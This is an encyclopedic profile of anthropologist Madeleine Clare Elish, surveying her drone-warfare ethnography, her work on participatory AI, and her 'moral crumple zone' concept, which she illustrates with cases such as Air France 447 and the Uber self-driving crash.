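# Madeleine Clare Elish, anthropologist of automation

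## Who is Madeleine Clare Elish, and what posts has she held?

Madeleine Clare Elish is a cultural anthropologist who studies automation and artificial intelligence (AI) through the people who work with it. She has done fieldwork in the US Air Force, commercial aviation, the driverless-car industry, farming and emergency medicine. She trained at MIT and Columbia University, spent several years at Data & Society, a non-profit research institute in New York, and moved to Google in 2020. Her best-known idea is the "moral crumple zone", her term for a person who is blamed when an automated system they barely controlled fails.

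In most of this work, Elish examines who is actually doing a task that people and machines share, and who is held responsible when it goes wrong.

Her usual method is ethnography, which means observing and talking with people in their own setting over a long period. An ethnographer studying a hospital, for example, spends months on the wards. Elish studies sociotechnical systems, the combinations of machines, people, rules and organisations that together produce an outcome. An airliner's autopilot, the pilots, their training and the airline's procedures are all part of one such system. Many of these systems have a "human in the loop", a person who must supervise or approve what the automated part does, like a driver who has to watch the road while the car steers itself. The phrase suggests that this person is in charge, and Elish has spent much of her career asking how far that is true.

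### From computer advertisements to drones

Elish earned a bachelor's degree in art history at Columbia in 2006 and then a master's in comparative media studies at MIT. For her master's thesis, *The Evolution of Intimacy* (Elish, 2010), she collected more than 500 magazine advertisements for personal computers from 1984 to 1987 to study how they had made a place for the computer in the home. She chose those years because the market had steadied. Shipments in the United States had grown by 700% between 1981 and 1984, sales were levelling off by 1987, and the World Wide Web did not yet exist. About 6.5% of American households used a computer at home in 1984, and over 14% did in 1986. People had not yet settled on what the computer meant to them, and advertisers were helping to shape that meaning. Elish argued that the computer, once a symbol of military and corporate control, came to represent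 individual freedom.

Elish already held the position in her thesis from which she later wrote about drones and AI. She rejected technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts. She instead adopted the "social shaping of technology" approach of the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judith Wajcman. They objected to determinism partly on political grounds, because people who believe that technology simply arrives will ask how to adapt to it rather than how to shape it.

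Advertisements are good evidence of what sellers wanted a computer to mean, but weaker evidence of what it meant to families. The sample was also lopsided, with about 73% of it from *TIME*. Elish took this as a sign that manufacturers were still aiming mainly at business readers. She mentioned in passing that someone studying a present-day technology could use ethnography, as she did in her next project.

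For her doctorate at Columbia, Elish did fourteen months of fieldwork between 2010 and 2015 at six places in the United States, among Air Force officers, retired military personnel, defence contractors, people in the drone industry and academic researchers. Her dissertation, *24/7* (Elish, 2018), examined drone warfare as a form of work with its own division of labour. Her adviser was the anthropologist Nadia Abu El-Haj. The acknowledgements also name Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist known for studying how people use machines in practice, as "a profound influence" on her graduate years. Suchman is among the writers Elish cites for a claim that recurs in her later work, that new technology tends to hide and rearrange human labour more than eliminate it.

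### Data & Society

While still a doctoral student, Elish was a research analyst on Data & Society's Intelligence and Autonomy Initiative, according to ITIF's *Madeleine Clare Elish*, an early biography that the Washington think tank published when she expected to finish her doctorate in 2016. Data & Society (2014) announced the initiative that September as a two-year project, with money from the MacArthur Foundation, on "intelligent systems", meaning automated systems that pass judgment on data and exercise control in place of human managers. It ran until 2018, with further support from Microsoft Research and the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund. Elish later became Data & Society's research lead for the initiative.

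The project started from the premise that debate about AI had swung between utopia and catastrophe, and that rules for these systems should rest on knowledge of how they work in ordinary use. Data & Society's *Intelligence and Autonomy* lists work including a history of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots, research on how Uber's ratings might let customers' prejudices influence decisions about drivers, and a 2015 forum that used commissioned science fiction about medicine, labour, cities and war to get people from different professions planning together. Elish also wrote for general readers in *Slate*, *Quartz* and *Vice*.

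Her main collaborator in this was Tim Hwang, a researcher with a law and technology consultancy who later led Google's public policy work on AI. The two wrote the autopilot history in 2015, and in 2016 they published *An AI Pattern Language*, a booklet based on interviews with people in the AI industry about the social problems they kept meeting and how they handled them. Hwang has described the moral crumple zone as a joint product. In an October 2018 interview with Chalabi in *A Guide to Infrastructures*, he spoke of "what we called" the moral crumple zone, and he and Elish had used the phrase in a *Quartz* article in July 2015. Elish alone wrote the 2016 paper that set out the idea at length.

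Elish also worked with two other collaborators in the same period. She and danah boyd, the founder of Data & Society, wrote a 2018 article criticizing the habit of treating big data and AI as a kind of magic. She and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, a researcher on technology and work, studied how a hospital adopted a machine-learning tool for detecting sepsis. Watkins was also one of her co-authors on Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report on algorithmic impact assessment, the practice of documenting a system's likely effects on people so that others can hold its makers or users to account.

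The sepsis study came out of AI on the Ground, a programme that Elish co-founded and led at Data & Society. The programme focused on organisations that were installing AI, whereas the earlier initiative had covered history, law and fiction. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Madeleine Clare Elish*, the aim was to examine "who benefits, who is harmed, and who is accountable" once a system is in use outside the laboratory. Elish was also a research associate at the institute, a university department that studies the internet and society, from March 2020 to February 2022.

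In the same years she helped run the main academic conference on these subjects, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). She was general co-chair for 2021 with William Isaac of DeepMind and Richard Zemel of the University of Toronto. The pandemic forced the meeting online, from 3 to 10 March. The three chairs wrote in their welcome to ACM FAccT (2021) that they wanted to maintain the standard of the computer science while giving more room to the social sciences and humanities, and to bring in disciplines and regions that the conference had neglected. The programme committee accepted 82 of 328 submissions. The post mattered for an anthropologist because FAccT is one of the places where computer scientists decide what counts as research on fairness.

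### Google

Elish changed employers while preparing that conference. Isaac, Elish and Zemel still listed her as program director at Data & Society in an early notice to prospective participants. According to her speaker's biography for a 2020 panel discussion, she had "recently joined Google" as a senior research scientist on its Ethical AI team, part of Google Research.

She then became head of responsible AI for Google Cloud, the division that sells computing and AI services to other organisations. Data & Society's *Madeleine Clare Elish*, the institute's profile of her as a current affiliate, describes the job as overseeing the strategy and operations of "AI product governance", Google Cloud's internal process for deciding how to build and release its AI products. She also advised Google's own teams and its outside customers, organisations of the sort she used to study, on responsible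 use. The Org's *Madeleine Clare Elish*, an entry in an online directory of company staff, gives the same job title. Neither profile dates the appointment.

Her current post is less certain. In June 2026, another version of her Data & Society profile had the heading "Head of Evaluations, Responsible Development and Innovation, Google DeepMind", but the biography below it still listed her as head of responsible AI for Google Cloud. DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory, so these are different jobs in different parts of the company. Somebody probably updated the heading but not the biography, though no second source confirms or dates the move.

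The DeepMind post does exist. Google DeepMind advertised it as *Head of Evaluations*, with a closing date of 7 August 2024. The holder would manage a team of specialists, plan the responsibility and safety tests that the laboratory's most advanced models undergo before launch, bring in outside organisations to examine the models, and report the results to the leadership of DeepMind and Google. The advertisement does not name Elish. If she took this job, she presumably did so after the closing date, and moved from governing products that customers use to testing models before their release.

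Very little of her work at Google is public. The profiles and the advertisement list duties, but they don't show which products her team changed or stopped, or whether the company followed her advice when doing so was expensive.

### Power to the People?

Elish's main research publication from her Google years, and apparently the latest, is *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022). It examines the growing trend of "participatory" AI, in which developers invite the public, or the people a system affects, to help make it. Six of the seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind. The first author, Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation and University College Dublin, did the work as an intern at DeepMind. Elish is listed fifth, and the paper does not separate her contribution from the others'.

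Elish and her co-authors favour participation but are suspicious of much that goes by the name. Part of their case is historical. In the 1970s and 1980s, Scandinavian researchers wanted workers to have more control over wages and the allocation of tasks. A British school, the socio-technical systems approach, treated the technology, the workers and their surroundings as one system and wanted the workers to help design all of it. American corporations took up participatory design in the same decades to get better office products at lower cost, whether or not the people they consulted gained anything. The darkest precedent is British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s, which worked through local chiefs and could therefore claim that the governed took part in their own government. Elish and her co-authors also draw on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 essay on citizen participation, which warns that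 participation without a redistribution of power lets the powerful claim to have considered every side while only some sides benefit.

Much depends on what participants can change. When developers want help labelling data or improving a model, they usually set the participants' tasks in advance and tell them little about the larger system. Surveys, focus groups and co-design workshops give people some influence over a product, within limits the company has set. A community can also run a project around its own needs and abandon it if it stops serving them. Birhane and colleagues clearly prefer this last arrangement, but concede that it is rare in AI because it is slow and expensive and the field values efficiency and record scores.

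The paper works through three cases. Masakhane is an online community of more than 400 people from over 20 countries who build machine translation for African languages. It set no entry requirements or fixed roles, its members voted on meeting agendas, and it produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 African languages. Its openness is also a weakness, because a company with more data and computing power could take the results and keep the profit. Māori speakers in New Zealand guarded against this. In ten days in 2018 they recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language, then declined to share the recordings, insisting that any technology made from them be built by Māori and benefit Māori first. The paper counts such a refusal as a form of participation, but does not weigh the drawback that well-meaning outsiders cannot use the recordings either.

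The third case, Google's Data Cards Playbook, is a set of activities and templates for documenting datasets, with guidance on identifying the people who have a stake in them. The paper acknowledges that the playbook can improve data and make it more transparent, but participants get set roles and clear tasks, with little or no room to argue about what the resulting system is for. Well-documented data can still go into a computer-vision system that targets refugees, and greater accuracy would then make matters worse for them.

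The paper also describes limits that apply to every kind of participation. A company's workshop cannot replace democratic government, in which citizens have a right to decide and officials answer to them. Inclusion differs from participation, since a person can belong to a group without ever speaking or voting in it. Any invitation also leaves somebody out, typically the worst-off and those without the time to attend. Taking part is a burden, because people must learn enough about a technical system to judge it.

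The paper argues from history and three chosen examples, and does not test whether participation produces better or fairer AI. It acknowledges that the benefits its authors value most, such as a sense of empowerment, come slowly and are hard to measure. If nobody can measure them, it will be hard to tell a firm that takes participation seriously from one that only appears to. Instead of a measure, the paper offers seventeen questions for anyone planning such a project. One asks what would allow participants to question whether the product should exist, and probably nothing would allow that in a company that has already decided to sell it.

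## What did her research on military drones find?

Elish's drone research examines how much human work an "unmanned" aircraft needs, who does that work, and why most Americans never notice it. She studied the Predator and the Reaper, armed surveillance drones about the size of a small private plane. US Air Force crews fly them over countries such as Afghanistan and Iraq from bases in the United States. She did not study the CIA's separate drone programme. Elish set out her findings in her dissertation, *24/7*, and her 2017 article "Remote Split" covers the same material as its first chapter.

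### Getting access

Her full-time fieldwork ran from August 2013 to December 2014. She gained access through the annual conference of AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, which draws 8,000 to 10,000 people. A retired fighter pilot told her about the conference and introduced her to other officers there. For several months she negotiated with the Office of the Chief Scientist of the Air Force over a joint project that would have let her interview pilots, but the plan fell through. Her university's ethics rules required her to follow a Defense Department directive that severely limited research on military personnel. She met journalists who got further onto the bases than she did.

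Elish went to places where people involved with drones gathered, including job fairs, laboratory meetings and protests. She spent four months as a visiting scholar at MIT, where she met officers who were writing doctorates on drones. She also volunteered for six months with a group that promoted civilian drones and was led mostly by former Air Force officers. At one base she interviewed a commander, then returned the next day to stand with the anti-drone protesters across the road. One protester wondered whether Elish worked for the FBI. A lieutenant recognised her, the base ran a background check, and she never saw the training mission that the commander had tentatively promised to show her.

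Elish never watched a live mission, so she had to rely on documents for what happens during one. She also did not speak to anyone who had survived a drone attack. To protect her sources, she gave the bases false names and merged several people into single characters. Her evidence is useful for learning how officers explain and defend their work, but it cannot show how common a given view was, and nobody can check quotations from composite characters. Most of the people she met were officers, with careers invested in the Air Force, whereas the former crew members who have publicly condemned drone work were enlisted.

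### How remote split operations work

The Air Force splits the flying of one drone between crews on different continents, an arrangement it calls "remote split operations". A launch crew, often private contractors, works at a base fairly near the war zone. Using a direct radio link, the crew gets the drone into the air and checks its systems. It then contacts a crew in the United States by telephone or text chat and hands over control.

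From that point the signals go through a leased commercial satellite to a US base in Europe, then to America by undersea cable. The trip takes about a second and a half each way, so a pilot who moves the controls waits about three seconds to see the result, which is too long for a safe landing. The satellite link also drops out fairly often. For both reasons, the launch crew has to stay near the runway and take back control of the aircraft for the landing.

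The American crew sits in a trailer about the size of a shipping container. The pilot flies the drone and controls its weapons, a sensor operator works the cameras and the laser that guides the missiles, and a mission coordinator sits with them. Analysts at other bases, in states such as Florida and Virginia, study the video. Most Air Force missions support troops on the ground, so the crew also talks to those troops and their commanders. Military lawyers assess a target before a strike.

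Elish takes her staffing figures from Michael Kreuzer, an Air Force officer. A round-the-clock operation requires four aircraft and 210 people, with 61 near the war zone and 149 in the United States. Of the 210, only 14 are pilots, while another 14 are sensor operators and 56 are intelligence analysts. The total excludes the people who build the aircraft or write their software.

These numbers show that "unmanned" is an inaccurate description of drones. Elish gives no comparable count for a fighter jet, which also depends on mechanics, analysts and planners, so the numbers do not show that a drone needs more people than an ordinary warplane.

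### Was it inevitable?

Elish argues that American commanders had to believe certain things about war before they adopted "remote split" missions, in which drones are flown from another continent. Above all, they had to believe that digital data gives a true picture of a battlefield and that people far apart can divide up the work of fighting. She traces these beliefs through three conflicts. Her account differs from the usual histories of drones, which treat remote split operations as the next step in a steady improvement in aircraft, from balloons through radio-controlled planes to the Predator. The Predator had been in use since 1995, but the first remote split mission took place in September 2001. Canada did not adopt the arrangement, and Britain began using it only in 2012.

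In Vietnam, the Defense Department tried to block the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the North's supply route through Laos, with an "electronic battlefield". Aircraft dropped thousands of sensors that reacted to sound, movement and smell. From 1967 to 1972, computers at a secret base in Thailand turned the signals into predicted targets, and pilots bombed those coordinates without being able to see through the jungle canopy. The system cost at least $6 billion and did not stop the supplies. North Vietnamese soldiers decoyed the sensors with cattle and bags of animal urine. The Pentagon nevertheless presented the base's impressive statistics as proof of success. Eric Herter, a veteran who had worked on the project, told an antiwar hearing in 1971 that it was hard to feel responsible for such a war, because no one person played a decisive part in it.

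In the Gulf War of 1991, military spokesmen also promoted the precision of their weapons, saying that fewer than one guided bomb or missile in a thousand had gone astray into civilian areas. Government auditors later found that many claims about these weapons were overstated or impossible to verify. By then the Pentagon had embraced the idea that sensors, networks and accurate missiles could make war both cheaper and more humane.

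In the Balkans later that decade, the Predator sent video back to Washington, and generals started directing events from their desks. General Wesley Clark reportedly rang a commander to ask when he was going to deal with two Serb tanks by a bridge. Lawyers also became much more involved in choosing targets, which gave commanders a legal language for justifying strikes.

Legal concerns were also part of the reason the crews moved to the United States. In 2000 the CIA was testing control of the Predator from Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, while engineers worked on arming it. According to the journalist Richard Whittle, whose account Elish follows, officials feared legal and diplomatic trouble if Air Force officers carried out secret strikes from Germany. One proposal was to have a CIA man press the final button and let the officers do everything else. The engineers moved the controls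 to the United States instead. An officer had earlier told a contractor that the Air Force would never operate that way, when the contractor first suggested flying from Nevada so that pilots could be home for dinner.

This argument is persuasive about where the American crew sits, which was plainly a choice, but less so about the split itself, because the satellite delay requires a second crew near the runway. Britain's later adoption may also mean that the arrangement has practical advantages for other air forces. Elish chose her three wars partly because they mattered to the officers she met, and she does not claim that they make a complete history. They show which ideas were around when the Air Force adopted remote split, but not which ones were necessary for that decision.

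### Techno-autonomy

Elish coined "techno-autonomy" for the belief that autonomous machines are capable actors independent of the people who make and maintain them. She found this belief in the "roadmaps" in which the Pentagon and the Air Force tell contractors what they expect to buy. Air Force planners wrote in 2009 that people would increasingly be "on the loop" rather than in it, watching a machine carry out decisions. They predicted that by 2047 a drone would go from observing to acting in millionths or billionths of a second.

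Like Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber, Elish criticizes such documents for blurring what machines do now with what people hope they will do, which leaves readers thinking that today's drones are more independent than they are. The same planners admitted that networks fail, that no message is certain to arrive, and that the satellite capacity for 50 aerial patrols cost $25 million a year. But they treated these as engineering problems to fix and did not consider that a perfect video feed might still leave people unsure what they were looking at.

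She is a little hard on the planners, since the Pentagon's 2013 roadmap warns against using "autonomy" for what is only automation and acknowledges that software is only as good as the people who write it. Her technical scepticism is also dated. She objected that the planners expected to solve, within four to eight years, problems that AI researchers had failed to solve for decades, but AI has advanced a great deal since she wrote. Her point about labour holds up better, because a more capable machine still has owners, maintainers and someone who authorises its use.

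### The Uruzgan strike

Her main evidence about a real mission comes from the Air Force's investigation of an attack on 21 February 2010 in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The journalist David Cloud obtained the file, over 2,000 pages long, under the Freedom of Information Act.

An American special operations team on the ground was expecting an attack. Before dawn, a gunship crew noticed three vehicles about 12 kilometres from the team flash their headlights and begin travelling together. A Predator crew in Nevada followed the vehicles for some hours. Screeners in Florida watched the same video, and officers at Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan, monitored it along with the messages.

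The crew wanted to fire. The pilot said early on that he hoped they would get to shoot at the truck carrying the most men. When the screeners reported at least one child near a vehicle, the sensor operator swore, demanded a still picture and suggested that it might be a teenager. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children and slow to report a rifle. Later he confirmed that they had counted 21 "military-aged males", no women and two possible children. Over the next couple of minutes the children, whose age somebody put at about twelve, were called "adolescents" and then "teens". This guess, now treated as fact because it had been repeated, went out over the radio, and the ground commander probably heard it. The crew also debated for several minutes whether the trucks were Jeeps or Toyotas before settling on Fords, which suggests how little they could see.

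The ground force's command authorised an attack, and helicopters, not the drone, fired the missiles. The pilots stopped firing when they saw bright clothing and realised there might be women below. The passengers were villagers, including shopkeepers going for supplies, people looking for work or medical care, and people visiting relatives. The official American count was 16 men dead and 12 people wounded. Village elders counted 23 dead, including boys aged three and four, and Elish treats 23 as the minimum. The commanders responsible for reporting civilian casualties did not do so for more than five hours.

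The major general who investigated blamed poorly run command posts, the Predator crew, the decision to attack and badly defined terms. He called the crew "almost juvenile" in its eagerness to fire. Four officers received reprimands that damaged their careers. The main screener in Florida faced no military discipline because she worked for a contractor.

Elish does not excuse the crew, but she argues that responsibility also lies with the system that taught people what to look for. She objects that the general treated the deaths as a failure of professionalism, as though the rules were sound and people had merely followed them badly. She borrows the idea of "professional vision" from the linguistic anthropologist Charles Goodwin, who studied how members of an occupation learn to pick out and label what matters to them. Goodwin showed how expert police witnesses led a California jury to see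 Rodney King, a Black man whom officers had beaten on camera, as the threat. "Military-aged male" is a label of this sort, because it makes a man suspect before he has done anything.

The file supports Elish on how shaky the pictures were, but it also supports the general more than she allows. The screeners did report children, and an officer who came on duty at Kandahar that morning decided they should consult a lawyer before any strike. The passengers might have lived if the others had listened to the screeners and waited for the lawyer. Elish spreads responsibility across the network without saying how much belongs to each part, which is of limited help to anyone deciding whom to punish or what to change first.

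Uruzgan is also an extreme case, as she acknowledges, which is why investigators compiled 2,000 pages on it. She compares it with a study by Tim Cullen, an Air Force major who observed Reaper crews in training in 2010 and found them earnest and careful. They spoke of "building a picture" from video, chat messages and conversations with troops. The manufacturer had designed the control station without two-way contact with other teams, and crews had added it themselves. Even good crews, then, needed other people's help to work out what they were seeing, and the Uruzgan crew argued with the people who were helping them.

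### Knights or employees?

Fighter pilots have been seen as knights of the air since the First World War, but drone pilots run no physical risk, and Elish found that the Air Force was unsure how to regard them. It did not give them their own career track until 2011. In February 2013 the Pentagon announced a medal for people who affect combat from afar, ranked above the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart. Veterans' groups protested, critics mocked it as the "Nintendo medal", and a new defence secretary withdrew it within months.

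The officers she met defended the work as skilled service. A squadron commander she calls Colonel Weston said his pilots were saving lives on the ground every day, which he had seldom been able to do when he patrolled no-fly zones in a fighter. He also said his unit called the job "making the donuts", after a television advertisement about a baker who gets up every morning to do the same work. People talked about burnout, schedules and pay. Crews worked ten-hour shifts with no end to the mission in sight. Part-time members of the Air National Guard, a reserve force, flew many of the missions. They cost the government less if each stretch of duty stayed under thirty days, because housing and other allowances began only after that.

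They hardly talked about trauma, although the press had reported that drone pilots were suffering from it. Elish treats the evidence as inconclusive because the Air Force ran the studies itself and officers who admit to trauma may harm their careers.

### A war close to home

Elish concludes that drone war is hard for Americans to see because so much of it is nearby and dull, whereas most writers blame distance. At one base that had exchanged its F-16 fighters for Reaper drones, partly to avoid closure, a long-serving administrator told her that the war had become "more invisible". The jets had been loud, but the drones took off in the Middle East and their crews worked behind a wall. The AUVSI conference had free drinks, parties and sales talk, but no sign of the people the weapons would be used against. Elish proposes using "warzone" for every place where people carry out a war, including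 the American base, and keeping "battlefield" for the place where people are wounded and die.

Elish differs from Grégoire Chamayou, a French philosopher whose book-length theory of the drone argues that the technology cuts operators off from their own act and so makes killing easier. Elish studies the organisation around the weapon and declines to judge how easy it is to kill. She is closer to the geographer Derek Gregory, from whom she takes the point that military assumptions shape what drone crews see. She adds that training and professional habit shape it too.

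Elish overstates her difference from Gregory. Gregory (2012), in *Moving targets and violent geographies*, had already written that remote operations take place from home ground, and quoted an old prediction that air wars would end up there. They differ more over why the public fails to notice this, with Elish putting more weight on routine. In *Drone geographies*, Gregory discusses a play in which a drone pilot's two worlds merge, until a girl on her screen has her own child's face. He argues that audiences rarely make that connection because public attention has been "artfully orchestrated" away from it.

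Her fieldwork cannot settle this, because she studied people who work in the war, not the public that overlooks it. Some of her evidence also points to plain secrecy. When she asked a commander where she might meet off-duty pilots, he said they knew better than to tell her who they were.

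## What is a moral crumple zone, and does the idea hold up?

During her drone fieldwork, Elish also began studying who is held responsible for an accident when people and machines share control. She started with the history of aircraft autopilots, and this work led to the idea of the moral crumple zone.

### The autopilot lawsuits

Elish and Tim Hwang wanted to know who would be liable when driverless cars crashed. Such cars were not yet on sale, so they looked at the autopilot and cruise control, two older machines that had taken over part of a person's job. Elish and Hwang (2015) recount in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* that newspapers were announcing "foolproof" aircraft as early as 1916. In 1947 a US military plane crossed the Atlantic under automatic control, and *Time* described the crew playing cards and reading books while "the Brain" flew. Courts mostly left liability for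 crashes with pilots and airlines instead of shifting more of it to the makers of this equipment.

Lawsuits over autopilots began in the 1950s. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet, and the plaintiff blamed the air traffic controllers. The court blamed the pilot for not switching on the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), an airliner hit a mountain, and the plaintiff argued that the crew had accidentally turned off the autopilot because its switch had no guard. Bendix, which made the autopilot, won because its manual had warned about the switch. Aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs now very rarely win against autopilot makers.

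A federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. Courts have applied it to pilots who used the autopilot, ignored it or acted on its faulty information. They have treated drivers similarly. In 1969 a New Jersey man contested a speeding ticket by arguing that his cruise control had been driving, and lost. Elish and Hwang called the operator a "liability sponge", who absorbs liability for actions that many other people and machines contributed to.

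The cases are less one-sided than the paper's title, and Elish and Hwang call the early ones mixed. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), a faulty autopilot threw the plane into a sudden manoeuvre that injured a passenger, and an appeals court ruled that the airline had to show it could not have known about or prevented the fault. In another case the aircraft's manufacturer lost. Airlines were the usual defendants in the early cases, so often a company, not the pilot, risked having to pay. Elish and Hwang discuss a handful of lawsuits and do not count how often each side won.

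They predicted that driverless cars would cause no legal crisis, because courts would keep blaming the operator. They thought this unfair to car buyers, who have no pilot's training and cannot judge the risks. They proposed holding manufacturers strictly liable, meaning without proof of negligence, unless the manufacturer tells users how the system makes decisions and gives them adequate means to step in.

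### From conference talk to article

After the *Quartz* article with Hwang, Elish developed the idea for We Robot, a conference on robots, law and policy. Her acknowledgements date the talk to 2015, probably by mistake, since University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* announces it for 1 April 2016, with Rebecca Crootof as discussant. Elish (2016) put a version online two days after the talk, and the final article, *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), appeared in the journal *Engaging Science, Technology, and Society*.

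The idea changed a little between the talk and the article. The article drops the talk's discussion of automated warfare and adds a fatal crash from 2018. Elish also softened the definition. In 2016 she described the operator as a component "that is intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties, and in 2019 as one that "bears the brunt" of responsibility. The later wording is easier to defend because it does not require proof that anyone planned the outcome.

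A car's crumple zone is designed to fold up in a crash and absorb the force, which protects the driver. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame and punishment for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. That person is usually the operator nearest to the accident, though designers, managers and regulators may have had as much control or more, earlier and somewhere else.

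### Air France 447

Her most detailed case is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. All 228 people on board died.

On this type of aircraft, the pilot's controls send instructions to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. In the usual mode, Normal Law, the computer overrides any action that would make the plane stall. A stall happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. If the computer loses information it needs, it switches to Alternate Law, which gives the pilots more direct control but removes the protection against stalling.

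Ice crystals blocked the Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without their readings, so the plane went into Alternate Law and an alarm sounded. One of the two junior pilots pulled back on the stick, which raised the nose, and a synthetic voice announced a stall. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose and picking up speed, and the plane was high enough to do this easily, but the pilot kept trying to climb. The wings should have been meeting the air at about 3 degrees and would stall at 10, but the angle reached 23. The other junior pilot tried to take over, but neither man could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and one pushed forward while the other pulled back.

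The stall warning then began to mislead the pilots. At 41 degrees the angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

The French accident investigators concluded that the frozen sensors started the chain of events and that the crew's responses led to the crash. They also cited poor training and the feedback the aircraft gave its pilots. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

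Elish attributes the crew's confusion to the handoff problem, in which people struggle to take over suddenly from an automated system they were only monitoring. Attention drifts when there is little to do, and skills fade without practice. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots mainly watch the systems. She notes that Google's driverless-car team changed its approach after deciding it could not solve this problem.

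The rules for approving autopilots assume that the handoff works. Under the American guidance that Elish cites, an autopilot is acceptable if a pilot has a set time to take over when it malfunctions. Elish and Hwang put this at three seconds in a climb, cruise or descent and one second when manoeuvring or approaching a runway, and they knew of no research behind either number. Regulators certify the software, but nobody certifies it together with the pilot. The autopilot on Flight 447 disconnected as designed, so by this standard it had not failed, and the pilots were the only part of the system that could have.

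This step of the argument is weaker than it looks because the guidance covers small aircraft, while airliners come under separate rules. Elish would need to show that the rules for the A330 have the same gap. Her point about the handoff does not depend on these rules.

On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the crash, reversing an April 2023 decision that had cleared them. The earlier court had found some careless errors but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The aviation magazine Airways reports that the appeals court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" because they could have prevented the accident by dealing sooner with known risks, including sensor icing and inadequate pilot training. Each company received the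 maximum fine of €225,000, and both said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026).

The ruling supports Elish's account of what went wrong on the flight. It also shows that blame does not always stay with the operator, although the courts took 17 years to move it in this case.

### Three Mile Island and the Uber crash

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. A relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, thought there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later the *Los Angeles Times* blamed "human error" in a headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but also stated that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish puts more weight on the design of the control room and on managers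 who had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking. Within days, the police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020 (DW, *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash*, 2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). The offence will count as a misdemeanour if she completes her probation, according to the local broadcaster KTNV.

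Vasquez is a difficult example for Elish, because police said Vasquez had been streaming a television programme. She denied using her phone at the time, but federal investigators named her failure to watch the road as the main cause of the crash. If they were right, she had control over at least the main cause. Elish answers that the job was unreasonable to begin with, since the handoff problem was well known. She told MIT Technology Review that regulators should consider whether companies give safety drivers a reasonable role.

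### When the maker takes the blame

Elish does not think every automated system has a moral crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. If a technician typed a certain series of commands too quickly, the machine delivered radiation but reported that it had not, so the technician gave the dose again. Patients and families sued the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* blamed a "computer mistake" in a headline.

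Elish draws three conditions from the contrast. A moral crumple zone is likely to form straight after a widely reported accident, whereas the Therac-25 overdoses became public only after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. The operator must also have been in a position to notice a problem. The Therac-25 technicians had no sign of one except patients' complaints of pain, while the Three Mile Island operators and the Air France pilots had alarms going off. Finally, the technology must have worked as designed. The Therac-25 had an obvious defect, so people had something other than the technician to blame.

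Not all of her own cases meet the last condition. A valve jammed at Three Mile Island, and Uber's software misidentified a pedestrian, which looks more like the Therac-25 than Flight 447. The police chief still played down Uber's fault within days, so the timing of the publicity may matter more than whether there was a defect. With only one counterexample, it is hard to say which condition matters.

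She also insists that the term means more than "scapegoat". People choose a scapegoat after something has gone wrong, whereas a moral crumple zone is largely in place beforehand, in the regulation that makes the pilot responsible, the certificate that covers only the software, and the job of taking over in an emergency. After an accident, these make the technology seem faultless and the operator seem like the defective part, even if nobody set out to blame anyone.

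Some readers have taken her to mean something stronger. In *Why blame humans?* (2016), Cameron Shelley responded to the popular version of her argument, published in *Slate* in June 2016. He took her view to be that the main function of airline pilots is to take the blame when something goes wrong. Elish does not go that far in her 2019 article, and she allows that a moral crumple zone can arise by accident.

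### Weak points in the argument

Elish chose a few famous accidents because they illustrate the pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. She quotes headlines but does not measure the coverage, and a reader could find other headlines. She says her subject is how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, and she leaves theories of legal liability aside. But she expects these perceptions to influence the law, partly because people who believe an accident was their own fault may never sue.

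Elish concedes that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. She also accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because a machine cannot answer to society as a person can. She acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall, and she does not argue for less of it.

A harder problem is that Elish's definition depends on an operator getting too much blame, but she gives no way to work out how much would be right. The same gap weakens her account of the Uruzgan strike. Her argument shows that other people contributed to an accident, but a court or an employer still has to decide how much the operator's mistake should count.

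### Experiments on blame

Psychologists and engineers have tested part of the idea by asking people to assign responsibility for invented car crashes.

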